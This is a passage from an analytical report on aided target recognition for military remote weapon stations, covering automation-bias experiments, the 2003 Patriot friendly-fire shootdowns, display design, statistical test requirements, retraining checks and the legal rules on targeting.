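Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part, and the analysis included 29 of them. It left out the other seven because of discomfort, poor performance, incomplete data or drowsiness detected by the headset's eye tracking.

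The estimates did not clearly change the overall error rate, although the team had predicted that they would improve accuracy. Distance and the clarity of the uniform mattered more. The error rate averaged 40% for soldiers who started far away and 30% for those who started near. The table covers distant soldiers in an unblended uniform. An error among "enemy" answers means that a participant mistook a friend for an enemy.

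| Display | Share of "enemy" answers that were wrong | Printed 95% interval | Share of "friend" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Box and bar | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Box and dots | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.37 |

By the estimates alone, the bar doubled the share of "enemy" answers that were given for friends. But the intervals are wide, and those for the plain box and the dots overlap. The interval for the bar doesn't contain its own estimate of 0.39, so one of the two must be wrong. The misprint is probably in the interval, because the paper gives the difference between "enemy" and "friend" answers with the bar as 0.00, which fits two estimates of 0.39.

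The paper also doesn't directly compare the bar with the plain box for these soldiers. It offers weaker evidence, reporting that participants were more careful with "enemy" answers than with "friend" answers when they had only the box, but not when they had the estimates.

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see. This is plausible, and it is worrying because the simulated estimate was least accurate at a distance. Participants answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so many may have relied on the estimate before it had settled. When the target started nearby, only 5 to 10% of "enemy" answers were wrong with any of the displays.

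Software can influence identification even when it does not estimate threat. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people by day and by night. The software highlighted people without indicating which side they were on, but in some conditions it detected one side more often than the other. It helped the soldiers find people, especially at night, and they told friend from enemy better when a figure was highlighted. Their readiness to call a highlighted figure hostile also shifted with the software's bias, though less than the bias justified.

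Something similar could happen on a weapon station without anyone intending it. If a detector finds tanks more reliably than tractors, an experienced operator may come to treat any box as a sign of something military.

### False alarms or misses

A maker who sets a threshold chooses between more false alarms and more misses. Two experiments for the US Army compared the harm each does to the person using the software, and their results differed.

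Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, put 24 university students in a simulated gunner's seat. Each 15-minute route had ten hostile figures and ten civilians. The students searched for both while supervising or driving a ground robot and answering questions read out by a speech program. An aid indicated the direction of hostile figures with an on-screen icon and a vibrating belt. The aid was prone to false alarms for half of the students and to misses for the other half.

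| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile figure, alert | 10 | 2 |
| Hostile figure, no alert | 0 | 8 |
| No hostile figure, alert | 8 | 0 |
| No hostile figure, no alert | 2 | 10 |

Each aid was right 12 times in 20, so both count as 60% reliable in the report. A buyer could not tell them apart from that figure alone, although the first had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.56, and the second had a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1.

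Averaged over the three versions of the robot task, students with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66% of the hostile figures and 36% of the civilians. Those with the miss-prone aid found 55% of the hostile figures and 49% of the civilians. Neither aid marked civilians, so the civilian percentages indicate how much the students searched for themselves. With only 12 people in each group, these averages are rough, and the report doesn't claim that one aid was better overall.

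Its main finding is that the effect depended on how easily students said they could switch their attention. Those who said they could do this easily did worse with false alarms, apparently because they stopped following the alerts. Those who said they found it hard did worse with misses, because they depended on an aid that was usually silent. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aid.

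An earlier experiment that Chen and Terrence describe raises more concern about bystanders. When participants had a perfectly reliable aid for detecting hostile targets, they found more of those targets but significantly fewer civilians.

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, found that false alarms were clearly worse than misses. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on tanks in still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. Software put icons above the tanks, with a reliability of 25% to 100%. Its errors were misses (tanks without icons) for one group and false alarms (houses with tank icons) for the other.

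Missing icons never made people worse at finding tanks than they were without help, but false icons did, even when there were fairly few of them and every real tank had an icon too. People who saw false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. The effect was greatest for distant tanks. People spent less time searching each picture as false icons became more common, while those with missing icons searched longer as more went missing.

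The experiment's design may explain part of that gap. At 25% reliability, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks to find, 27 of them unmarked. The group with false icons apparently had only nine tanks and 27 marked houses. People tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, so this could have caused some of the misses that Monfort and colleagues attribute to false icons.

Differences between the tasks could also explain much of the conflict with the gunner experiment. Someone with unlimited time to study one still picture can find the tanks that software missed, but a student who is also driving a robot may never look in a direction without an alert. False icons in the grassland pictures also appeared directly on the houses and cluttered the view, while the gunner's aid gave only a direction. A crew with little else to do may therefore cope better with misses, while an overloaded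 crew may need more alerts even if many are false.

There is probably no single level of reliability at which an aid becomes useful. A review that Chen and Terrence cite found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. In the grassland pictures, however, an aid that missed three tanks in four did not harm detection.

### Wrong advice at West Point

In the experiments so far, people could see the software's marks while they searched. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separated a person's own judgement from the machine's advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

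Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After each answer, most received advice and could change their mind. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

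When the advice was wrong, about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the public's followed it, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The higher figures better measure how often a person fails to catch a machine's error.

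The paper suggests that military education and AI training explain the cadets' advantage. They may, but the groups differed in other ways. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

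Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45% in both groups. This figure is hard to accept because, in the public sample, they count 718 rejections of correct advice in 1,592 rounds. Only about half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject correct advice about nine times in ten. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

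Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The paper treats this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported description. A manufacturer's claim about testing could influence a crew in the same way.

Participants changed their answers only after receiving advice, so the experiment couldn't measure what people do when the software gives none. It therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a bystander the software hasn't marked with a box.

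### Time, and the effect of a good record

Time pressure may matter more than display design. The laboratory that ran the 2024 experiment had earlier run a slower version, reported in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). Forty soldiers judged whether approaching figures were friends or enemies, with the figures marked by a box, a soft glow or nothing. About a third of the civilians also had false markings. Neither form of marking clearly changed the number of errors. With the box, soldiers let the figure come to 25 metres before they answered, instead of about 28.

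In that version, they took 15.7 seconds on average and misjudged 6.6% of figures in an unblended uniform. In the 2024 version, points and the risk of a sudden shot encouraged speed. The average time fell to 3.3 seconds, and the estimated error rate for unblended uniforms rose to 27%. The soldiers, the starting distances and the second task also changed, so haste can't be the only explanation. But the difference in error rates is much larger than any clear effect of a box, bar or row of dots on overall errors.

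With a drone 17 seconds away, a human check may be much weaker than the same check in an unhurried demonstration.

A good record can weaken the check too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose a detector mislabels 10% of objects and the operator catches four errors in five, leaving 2% wrong. A better detector mislabels 2%, but the operator has stopped looking closely and catches only one error in five, leaving 1.6%. The software has improved fivefold, and the crew's final error rate has hardly changed. (These numbers are invented, and the true ones will differ from crew to crew.)

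### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. Patriot had classified the aircraft using radar rather than image recognition, and its operators acted on the classification within a minute or so.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types, and the aircraft's flight path met them. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The crew believed a missile was flying at them and fired in self-defence.

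The board found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, with less attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

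On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. With so few real targets, even a low rate of misclassification was likely to kill coalition aircrew. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

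Automation bias was only part of the cause, since the friend-identification equipment and communications had also failed. The crew had a minute to decide and almost nothing to compare the label with, so it is hard to blame them for trusting it.

Operators can also do terrible harm by going against a machine. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this, which seems too strong, because an operator still had to interpret the correct data. More human control, the remedy for Patriot, would not by itself have saved that aircraft.

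### A second screen

Unlike the Patriot crew, the CROWS crew in Afghanistan had someone to ask and, it seems, enough time to ask him. Specialist Cline's commander saw the same picture on a second screen and ordered him not to fire. No software had labeled the target, so neither man had to overcome a machine's suggestion.

A second person helps most when the two are likely to make different mistakes. If each followed a wrong label 8% of the time, roughly the cadets' rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would follow it in only about 0.6% of cases (0.08 × 0.08). If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 8% and the second screen would prevent no errors.

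Two people looking at the same image will often make the same mistake. The commander is more likely to help by knowing something the image doesn't show, such as a radio report that a friendly patrol is on that street. If his screen also shows the label "armed", he and the operator start from the same suggestion. It would make sense to show him the image without labels and let him say what he sees before he hears the operator's view. Rank can also weaken this check, because a junior gunner may defer to a commander as readily as to a computer.

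Cline's story is a single anecdote, and none of the experiments above tested pairs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### What to put on the screen

A designer has to decide whether to show the score, in what form, and when to show the label.

| Display | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Box and label, score hidden | No number to misread | Weak and strong detections look the same |
| Percentage | Keeps the detail | Operators may read it as a measured success rate |
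| Bands such as "low" and "high" | Quick to read | A tiny change in score can change the band |
| Ten dots | Easy to read as "eight in ten" | Scores of 0.96 and 0.999 both fill every dot |
| Label only after the operator has judged | The first judgement is the operator's own | Costs time, and the operator may still give way |

The experiments leave most of this unresolved. None compared percentages, bands and hidden scores on the same task. Gardony and colleagues cite earlier research in which people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, understood counts better than percentages. But their own dot display did not clearly outperform the bar, and neither clearly outperformed a plain box. The soft glow from the 2022 study was meant to distract people less than a box, but it had little effect on performance, and soldiers found it less pleasant to use.

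Any of these display formats can mislead if the underlying number doesn't fit local conditions. Where targets are rare, scores of 0.90 and 0.99 can mean 8% and 50% chances that an alert is correct, but a ten-dot display would show them as nine and ten dots, which look almost equally convincing. If the dots instead showed the share of local alerts that are correct, a share of 16% would fill only two.

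The threat estimate in the virtual-reality test ran from "friendly" to "enemy", with no place for a civilian. That was acceptable in the test, where every approaching figure was a soldier. On a real street, the software would have to put a farmer somewhere on the scale, and a score in the middle would look to the operator like a possible enemy. It would be more accurate to mark the farmer "unknown", or to show only what the object is.

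Hiding the score removes differences that often mean very little, such as that between 0.99 and 1.00, but it also removes the operator's warning that a label is unreliable. Showing bands instead of exact scores is a reasonable compromise if the limits come from local results and the names describe only the evidence, such as "clear view" or "few pixels". Operators would read a band called "hostile" as something like an order, even when the label was a weak guess.

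Delaying the label until the operator has made a judgment is the most promising choice for people and vehicles, though the evidence for it is indirect. Participants in the West Point experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and most kept to it when the advice was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that the order made the difference. The software could still draw a plain box immediately to show the operator where to look. The label would appear after the operator chose "armed", "unarmed" or "can't tell", and any disagreement would go to the commander.

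Against a fast drone in closed airspace, those seconds are too expensive, and an immediate label is probably better.

Operators' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display. In the grassland pictures, trust ratings were similar in both groups, although false icons had done far more damage. Among the student gunners, those with weaker spatial skills preferred the icon on the screen, even though the vibrating belt left their eyes free for the search. Counting errors takes more work, but it is easier with a display that asks for the operator's judgement before showing the software's label. Its log would hold the operator's first answer, the label and the final answer, so a reviewer could count how often operators changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the label, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

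## Testing a system before it is relied on

It is much better to discover on a test range that crews accept wrong labels than to discover it in service, when the gun is loaded, though testers can't find every such error. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. This sensitivity also makes it hard to generalise from any one test, so a good result is mainly evidence about the conditions that the testers sampled.

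### Before the first trial

Testers start by writing down what the station is for. The purpose should be specific enough to test, such as "detecting small drones over a closed base, by day and night, out to 600 metres, from a parked vehicle", rather than "protecting the force". They should also write down the limits, for example that crews are not allowed to rely on the label "person" if nobody plans to test the software on people.

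Next they list the conditions the station will meet, such as light, weather, distance and background, along with the other causes of failure described earlier. Three times of day, four kinds of weather, five distances, four backgrounds and three camera settings make 720 combinations. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, lists combinatorial testing as one useful method. With this method, 20 to 30 well-chosen runs can include every pair of conditions, such as snow with a forest background, at least once. This is a good way to find failures, but one run per pair gives almost no information about how often they happen.

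The third step is to gather test data. The manual distinguishes the developers' own data from an independent test set that they never see. This set must have "no common instance" with the other data and must include examples unlike those used in training. The rule is sensible, but neighbouring frames from one recording are different instances, so a test as easy as the one on which YOLOatr scored 99.6% might satisfy it. Testers should insist on test data from places, days and individual vehicles absent from training. The manual also allows synthetic images in the independent set, so a reviewer should ask for separate results on real images.

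Testers then set the pass marks before anyone has seen a result. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing even where the software only finds and tracks targets for an operator to select. But it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so someone still has to put a number on "acceptable".

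The testers run the software on the withheld footage only after that. They add a crew last, because an alert crew can hide the software's errors by correcting them.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose the software makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

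(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 trials without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000. Each error in the test raises the number of trials needed.

| Errors in the test | Trials for "below 1%" | Trials for "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
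| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A test that allows no errors can fail good software. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 trials. If the testers instead allow one error in 470 trials, its chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%. They have to choose between these rules before testing, because the bound on the error rate no longer holds if they extend the test after seeing an error.

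Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. Software that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a maker tests ten versions with that error rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many attempts the maker made before the one it advertises.

### 3,000 frames from 30 vehicle passes

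These formulas assume independent trials, so video frames should not be counted as separate trials. Suppose a truck drives past the camera 30 times, the camera records 100 frames on each pass, and the software labels all 3,000 frames correctly. Dividing 3 by 3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. That bound is too low because frames within a pass are very similar, and the software tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

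A standard correction from survey statistics uses r, the correlation between errors in frames from the same pass:

effective trials = frames / [1 + (frames per pass − 1) × r]

| r | Effective trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 9% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Nobody can estimate r from a test with no errors, because there is nothing to correlate. Unless an earlier test gives a value for r, it is safer to count passes and accept a bound near 10%.

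Thirty passes may amount to fewer than 30 independent tests. If three trucks made ten passes each on one afternoon, the testers sampled only three trucks and one afternoon, so they learned almost nothing about how the system performs in other weather.

The right unit also depends on the type of error. For misses, it is usually one pass by one object. For false alarms in an empty scene, it is a period of observation. For example, 300 hours without a false alarm support a claim of "fewer than one per 100 hours", provided the hours come from many different days.

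### Results by condition, and plenty of harmless objects

A pooled miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one condition, such as dusk, just as average recall can hide a group of people the detector often misses. Even if a system completes 300 trials without a miss, spread equally over ten conditions, each condition has only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate for each is about 10%. A buyer who needs evidence of a miss rate below 1% at dusk has to pay for about 300 trials at dusk.

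This quickly becomes expensive, though recognition tests cost less because they need no ammunition, and a roadside camera can film ordinary traffic for weeks. Simulation can add rare or dangerous situations, but any bound calculated from it applies only to the simulated world.

A test needs harmless vehicles as much as it needs targets. Suppose a test contains 50 tanks and 50 civilian trucks, and the software identifies every one correctly. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still 3 / 50, or 6%. If hostile vehicles are as rare as in the earlier example of 10,000, a 6% rate would make about six in seven alerts false, and a perfect score on this test can't rule that out. To support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, the software would have to classify 3,000 harmless vehicles without an error, and those vehicles should resemble the ones near the gun.

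Civilian tests of drone detectors already check for false alarms. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test protocol from the European standards committee, describes runs in which no drone enters the area, so that every alarm is false. It also calls for a falconer with birds, which a detector might mistake for drones. A weapon station that labels people would need equivalent tests with farm workers carrying tools, people on crutches, police officers and families in cars.

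### Calibration, tracks and unfamiliar objects

Testers check calibration on the withheld footage separately for each condition, which takes many objects. If labels scored 0.95 are really right 90% of the time, the standard error with 144 independent objects is 0.025, half the gap between the score and the true accuracy. Testers would therefore want about 150 objects in that score bin alone, for every condition in which the score is supposed to be meaningful.

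Testers should check tracking with staged crossings. Two people walk behind a truck and come out in a different order, or one stops and the other continues. The testers record how often a label moves to the wrong person and how long it stays there. About 300 varied crossings without such an error would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. Testers should also have people put down whatever caused the label "armed" and time how long the label lasts. The CEN protocol defines continuity as an object keeping the same track number. Neither that definition nor MOTA covers a label moving to the wrong person, so a weapon test has to count those errors separately.

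The testers must know where everything was at each moment. Drones in the protocol carry GPS loggers because wind pushes them off their planned paths, and all the equipment runs on synchronised clocks. If a drone is flying at 30 metres a second, a clock error of a tenth of a second puts its recorded position off by 3 metres. An ordinary GPS logger is too coarse to separate two people who pass within a metre of each other, so a second camera with a clear view would be better for tracking them.

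To test how the software handles unfamiliar input, testers show it objects that aren't on its list, such as an ambulance, a combine harvester or a kite. They record the scores and count how many objects get a listed label above the threshold. They also change the thermal colour scheme, dirty the window or disconnect a camera, and note whether the crew gets a warning or only sees fewer boxes. Once the makers have trained the software on these objects, the next test needs new ones.

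### The crew and the software together

A detector that passes tests run on it alone may still not help a crew. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's can badly understate how often a crew will accept a wrong label. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and operators usually overlook one wrong label in ten. If the errors were independent, a crew would accept a wrong label for 0.5% of objects. But software often fails on poor images, which are hard for people too. If all the wrong labels come from such images and operators overlook half of those labels, the figure is 2.5%.

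Testers can measure directly how labels affect decisions by having crews from the units that will use the station work through matched scenes, some with labels and some without, at the speed of real use. They then count the crews' final decisions, especially harmless objects approved as targets and real targets rejected. The test needs many crews, since 300 decisions by only five crews mostly show how those five perform, not how other crews would.

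Rare errors make this test difficult. If the software mislabels one object in 100, a session with 50 labels has a 61% chance of containing no wrong labels. Testers can plant wrong labels, but crews who see one every few minutes will probably become more watchful than they would be in service. Spreading a few planted errors over long sessions is more realistic but takes more time and crews.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "not yet comprehensive or mature". A reviewer should therefore give more weight to a count of wrong decisions than to a score for "trust" or "teaming".

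### After retraining

Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so a fix for errors in snow can cause new errors in sunshine. Even two training runs on the same images can produce different models, as the Department of Defense manual recognises. Test results from before retraining therefore apply only to the old model.

The first check is to run both models on the same withheld footage and compare them object by object. Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 objects:

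| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 940 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 10 |

Errors fell from 40 to 30, but the new model gets 20 objects wrong that the old one got right, each of which should be checked. If most are ambulances, the update has made the station more dangerous to civilians despite the lower total. The improvement may also be due to chance. The models differ on 50 objects, and if each model were equally likely to be right on any of these, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five.

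Test footage also becomes less useful each time the makers learn which clips the software failed, because they can then fix the software for those specific clips. According to the manual, the independent test set should grow over time, which helps if the added footage comes from new places and days.

The Department of Defense directive requires further testing after changes, to check that critical safety features haven't degraded. It also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly. These aims conflict. Engineers might retrain a model overnight to recognise newly painted tanks, but nobody can film 3,000 new passes by morning. Rerunning old footage takes much less time and may reveal that the model now fails on something it used to handle, but it can't show how the model handles the new paint. Until field trials have covered the new paint, crews could keep the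 old model, or use the new one only within narrower limits. Pressure for faster approvals makes both options less attractive to commanders.

Each set of test results needs a version record that identifies the model, its training data, the threshold, the tracker settings, the camera software and the computer. Moving a model to a smaller computer requires a new test. The crew needs to be able to restore the previous version if the new one performs badly.

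### Logs and signs of drift

After an engagement, an investigator has to work out what the camera showed, what the software added and what the crew did. Each record helps establish a different one of these.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Raw video, without boxes | What anyone could have seen |
| All boxes and scores, including those below the threshold | What the detector found and the threshold hid |
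| Track links, and the frame or person each label came from | Whether the label belonged to this object |
| The screen as the crew saw it | What the operator had to go on |
| Zoom, camera choice, button presses and voice | What the crew checked and who approved |
| Mount direction, distance and vehicle position | Which real object was in the box |
| Software version and settings | Whether the crew was using the version that passed the tests |

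All the recordings from a test need to use the same clock. If the clock on the voice recording is two seconds fast, an order to hold fire given one second before a shot will seem to come one second after it.

The same logs can reveal drift, a gradual change in the images or in how people use the station that makes test results out of date. Signs include a change in the number of alerts per watch, the spread of scores, or how often operators reject a label. None of these is conclusive. For example, a fall in drone alerts can mean that there are fewer drones or that the system is missing more of them.

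Regular checks against a known object can help show whether a detector has got worse. Suppose the detector found 90% of drones in testing, and the crew flies its own drone past the station ten times a week in varied conditions. If nothing has changed, the detector would find six or fewer in only about one week in 80, so such a week is a good reason to investigate. Someone should also search a random sample of footage in which the detector drew no boxes, to look for objects it missed.

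The directive requires monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. The manual adds support for automated alerts and for returning to earlier versions or safer modes. Neither helps much unless somebody has decided in advance which number triggers a retest and who can take the software out of use.

### The Army's April 2026 trial on a CROWS station

In April 2026, the US Army tested automated fire control on a CROWS station at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Barth (2026) reports in an Army news story that the station destroyed drones while its vehicle was moving. Engineers had adapted Gunslinger, a program originally written for a reconnaissance aircraft, and connected it to the vehicle's sensors. A deputy project lead called the results "promising" and said that later tests would use faster vehicles and drones. According to the story, the software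 will improve accuracy and save ammunition in the future, "once matured".

The Department of War's *Army Armaments Center Develops New Counter-UAS Capability* (2026) gives nearly the same account. A photo caption dates a test to 23 June, the day Barth's story appeared, so it is unclear whether there was a second test.

| What a reviewer needs | What the Army announced |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, drones and hits | Drones destroyed, but no number |
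| Misses and false alarms | Nothing |
| Birds, friendly drones or other harmless objects in the test | Nothing |
| Distances, speeds, weather and light | A moving vehicle, in April |
| Who or what picked the target | Nothing |
| Results for recognition, separate from gunnery | No mention of image recognition |
| Whether the conditions were new to the developers | Nothing |
| Software version and later changes | An adapted Gunslinger, with more work to come |

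The trial is evidence that the station can hit a drone on the move, which is difficult and worth demonstrating, but it provides no public evidence about recognition. Even if the station destroyed ten drones in ten independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An early technology test doesn't have to answer all these questions, and the Army may have figures it hasn't published.

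The CEN protocol would fill many of the gaps. Its scripts specify each drone's model, height, speed and flight mode, and its testers log the weather and visibility. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), a summary of the protocol, reports that trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain were used to validate the method. Geert De Cubber, head of the project behind the protocol, told Janes (2023) that makers' claims to detect 90% or 95% of drones were "worthless" without a standard test. That is a little strong, since a maker could publish its own careful method, but a percentage published without a method deserves little weight.

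The protocol is a workshop agreement, not an official standard, and it has limits as a test of a weapon station. Its scenarios are civilian, such as prisons and stadiums, and its targets are all drones. It measures correct and false tracks by how long they last, so one false track lasting a minute counts the same as 60 lasting a second each, although the 60 would interrupt a crew far more often. The seconds within one flight also aren't independent trials.

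The protocol's scoring lets users choose how much weight to give detection, tracking and identification. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a system that scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 would have a combined score of 0.83, despite poor identification. A weapon therefore needs a separate pass mark for each. The Pentagon's manual is stronger on withheld data, crews and retesting, but it leaves the number of trials and the pass marks to each programme. A reviewer would want the manual's separation of developers from test data, the protocol's scripted runs and tests with empty skies, and enough independent trials to support the claimed error rate.

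## Deciding whether the output may inform a lethal decision

The law of armed conflict and a state's orders to its forces determine whether a crew may attack an object, even when the station has passed every test. Tests measure only how often the software labels an object correctly and how often a crew accepts a wrong label.

### The legal questions, and whom the rules bind

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Australia, Russia, Ukraine and China, as well as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, two of Bullfrog's customers. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are also outside it. However, governments generally accept the central rules on choosing targets as customary law, which binds every state, whether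 or not it has joined the treaty. They disagree more about what to do in cases of doubt and about whether custom requires a legal review of new weapons.

A crew first has to establish whether it may attack the person or object, which lawyers call distinction. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A truck carrying shells to the front meets this test and one carrying flour to a market normally doesn't, but a detector could label both "truck" with a score of 0.99. A correct "tank" label isn't always enough either, since destroying a burnt-out wreck usually brings no advantage.

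The crew often can't be sure whether a target is civilian. Under article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines doubt as a percentage. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In the Galić case (2003), the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, but in July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to say that commanders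 must presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

A confidence score can't be used to set a threshold for "doubt" about whether someone is a lawful target, because detectors can't detect lawful status. Even if a score did give the chance that someone was a lawful target, and a crew fired at everyone who scored 0.92, about eight in every 100 people shot would be people the crew had no right to attack. Most lawyers would probably call that doubt, although a soldier without software may make mistakes just as often without being shown a percentage.

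Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, as medical staff and the wounded are. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A second camera, a second screen and a link to other observers make more checks feasible, and the crew can't treat the bounding box as a substitute for them. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection. A label that averages older frames can keep the crew from seeing when this happens.

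Under the rule of proportionality in articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Counting the detection boxes near the target is a poor way to estimate that harm, because the detector misses some visible people and doesn't detect people inside buildings. If it finds 80% of the people visible in such scenes, four boxes suggest about five visible people, plus anyone indoors.

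| Legal question | What a box and score can add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| May anyone attack this person or object? | Some evidence of its visual class | Membership of a force, conduct, and how people are using an object |
| Is there doubt? | A low score is a reason for doubt | A high score doesn't remove doubt about status |
| Has the crew checked enough? | A place to look | Which other checks were feasible |
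| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | Some of the people in view | People the detector missed, where rounds may land, and the value of the attack |

Raising the threshold to 0.999 wouldn't change the last column. A smaller share of alerts would have the wrong visual class, but it would still be correct to label an off-duty policeman with a rifle an "armed person".

Before any crew uses the station, Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer needs the intended use in writing, because software acceptable for finding drones over a closed base may be unacceptable for labelling people in a town. Recognition software seems to need review if its labels influence who gets shot, even though some makers might argue that it is only a sensor aid.

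### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy, issued in January 2023, requires a legal review when the department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers software that finds, tracks and identifies possible targets or points them out to an operator. A remote weapon station with aided target recognition therefore falls under the directive even if a person makes every decision to fire.

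The directive requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators of these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy that covers systems as different as missiles and boats, but someone reviewing a particular gun has no minimum standard for the time, view or sources of information its operator must have.

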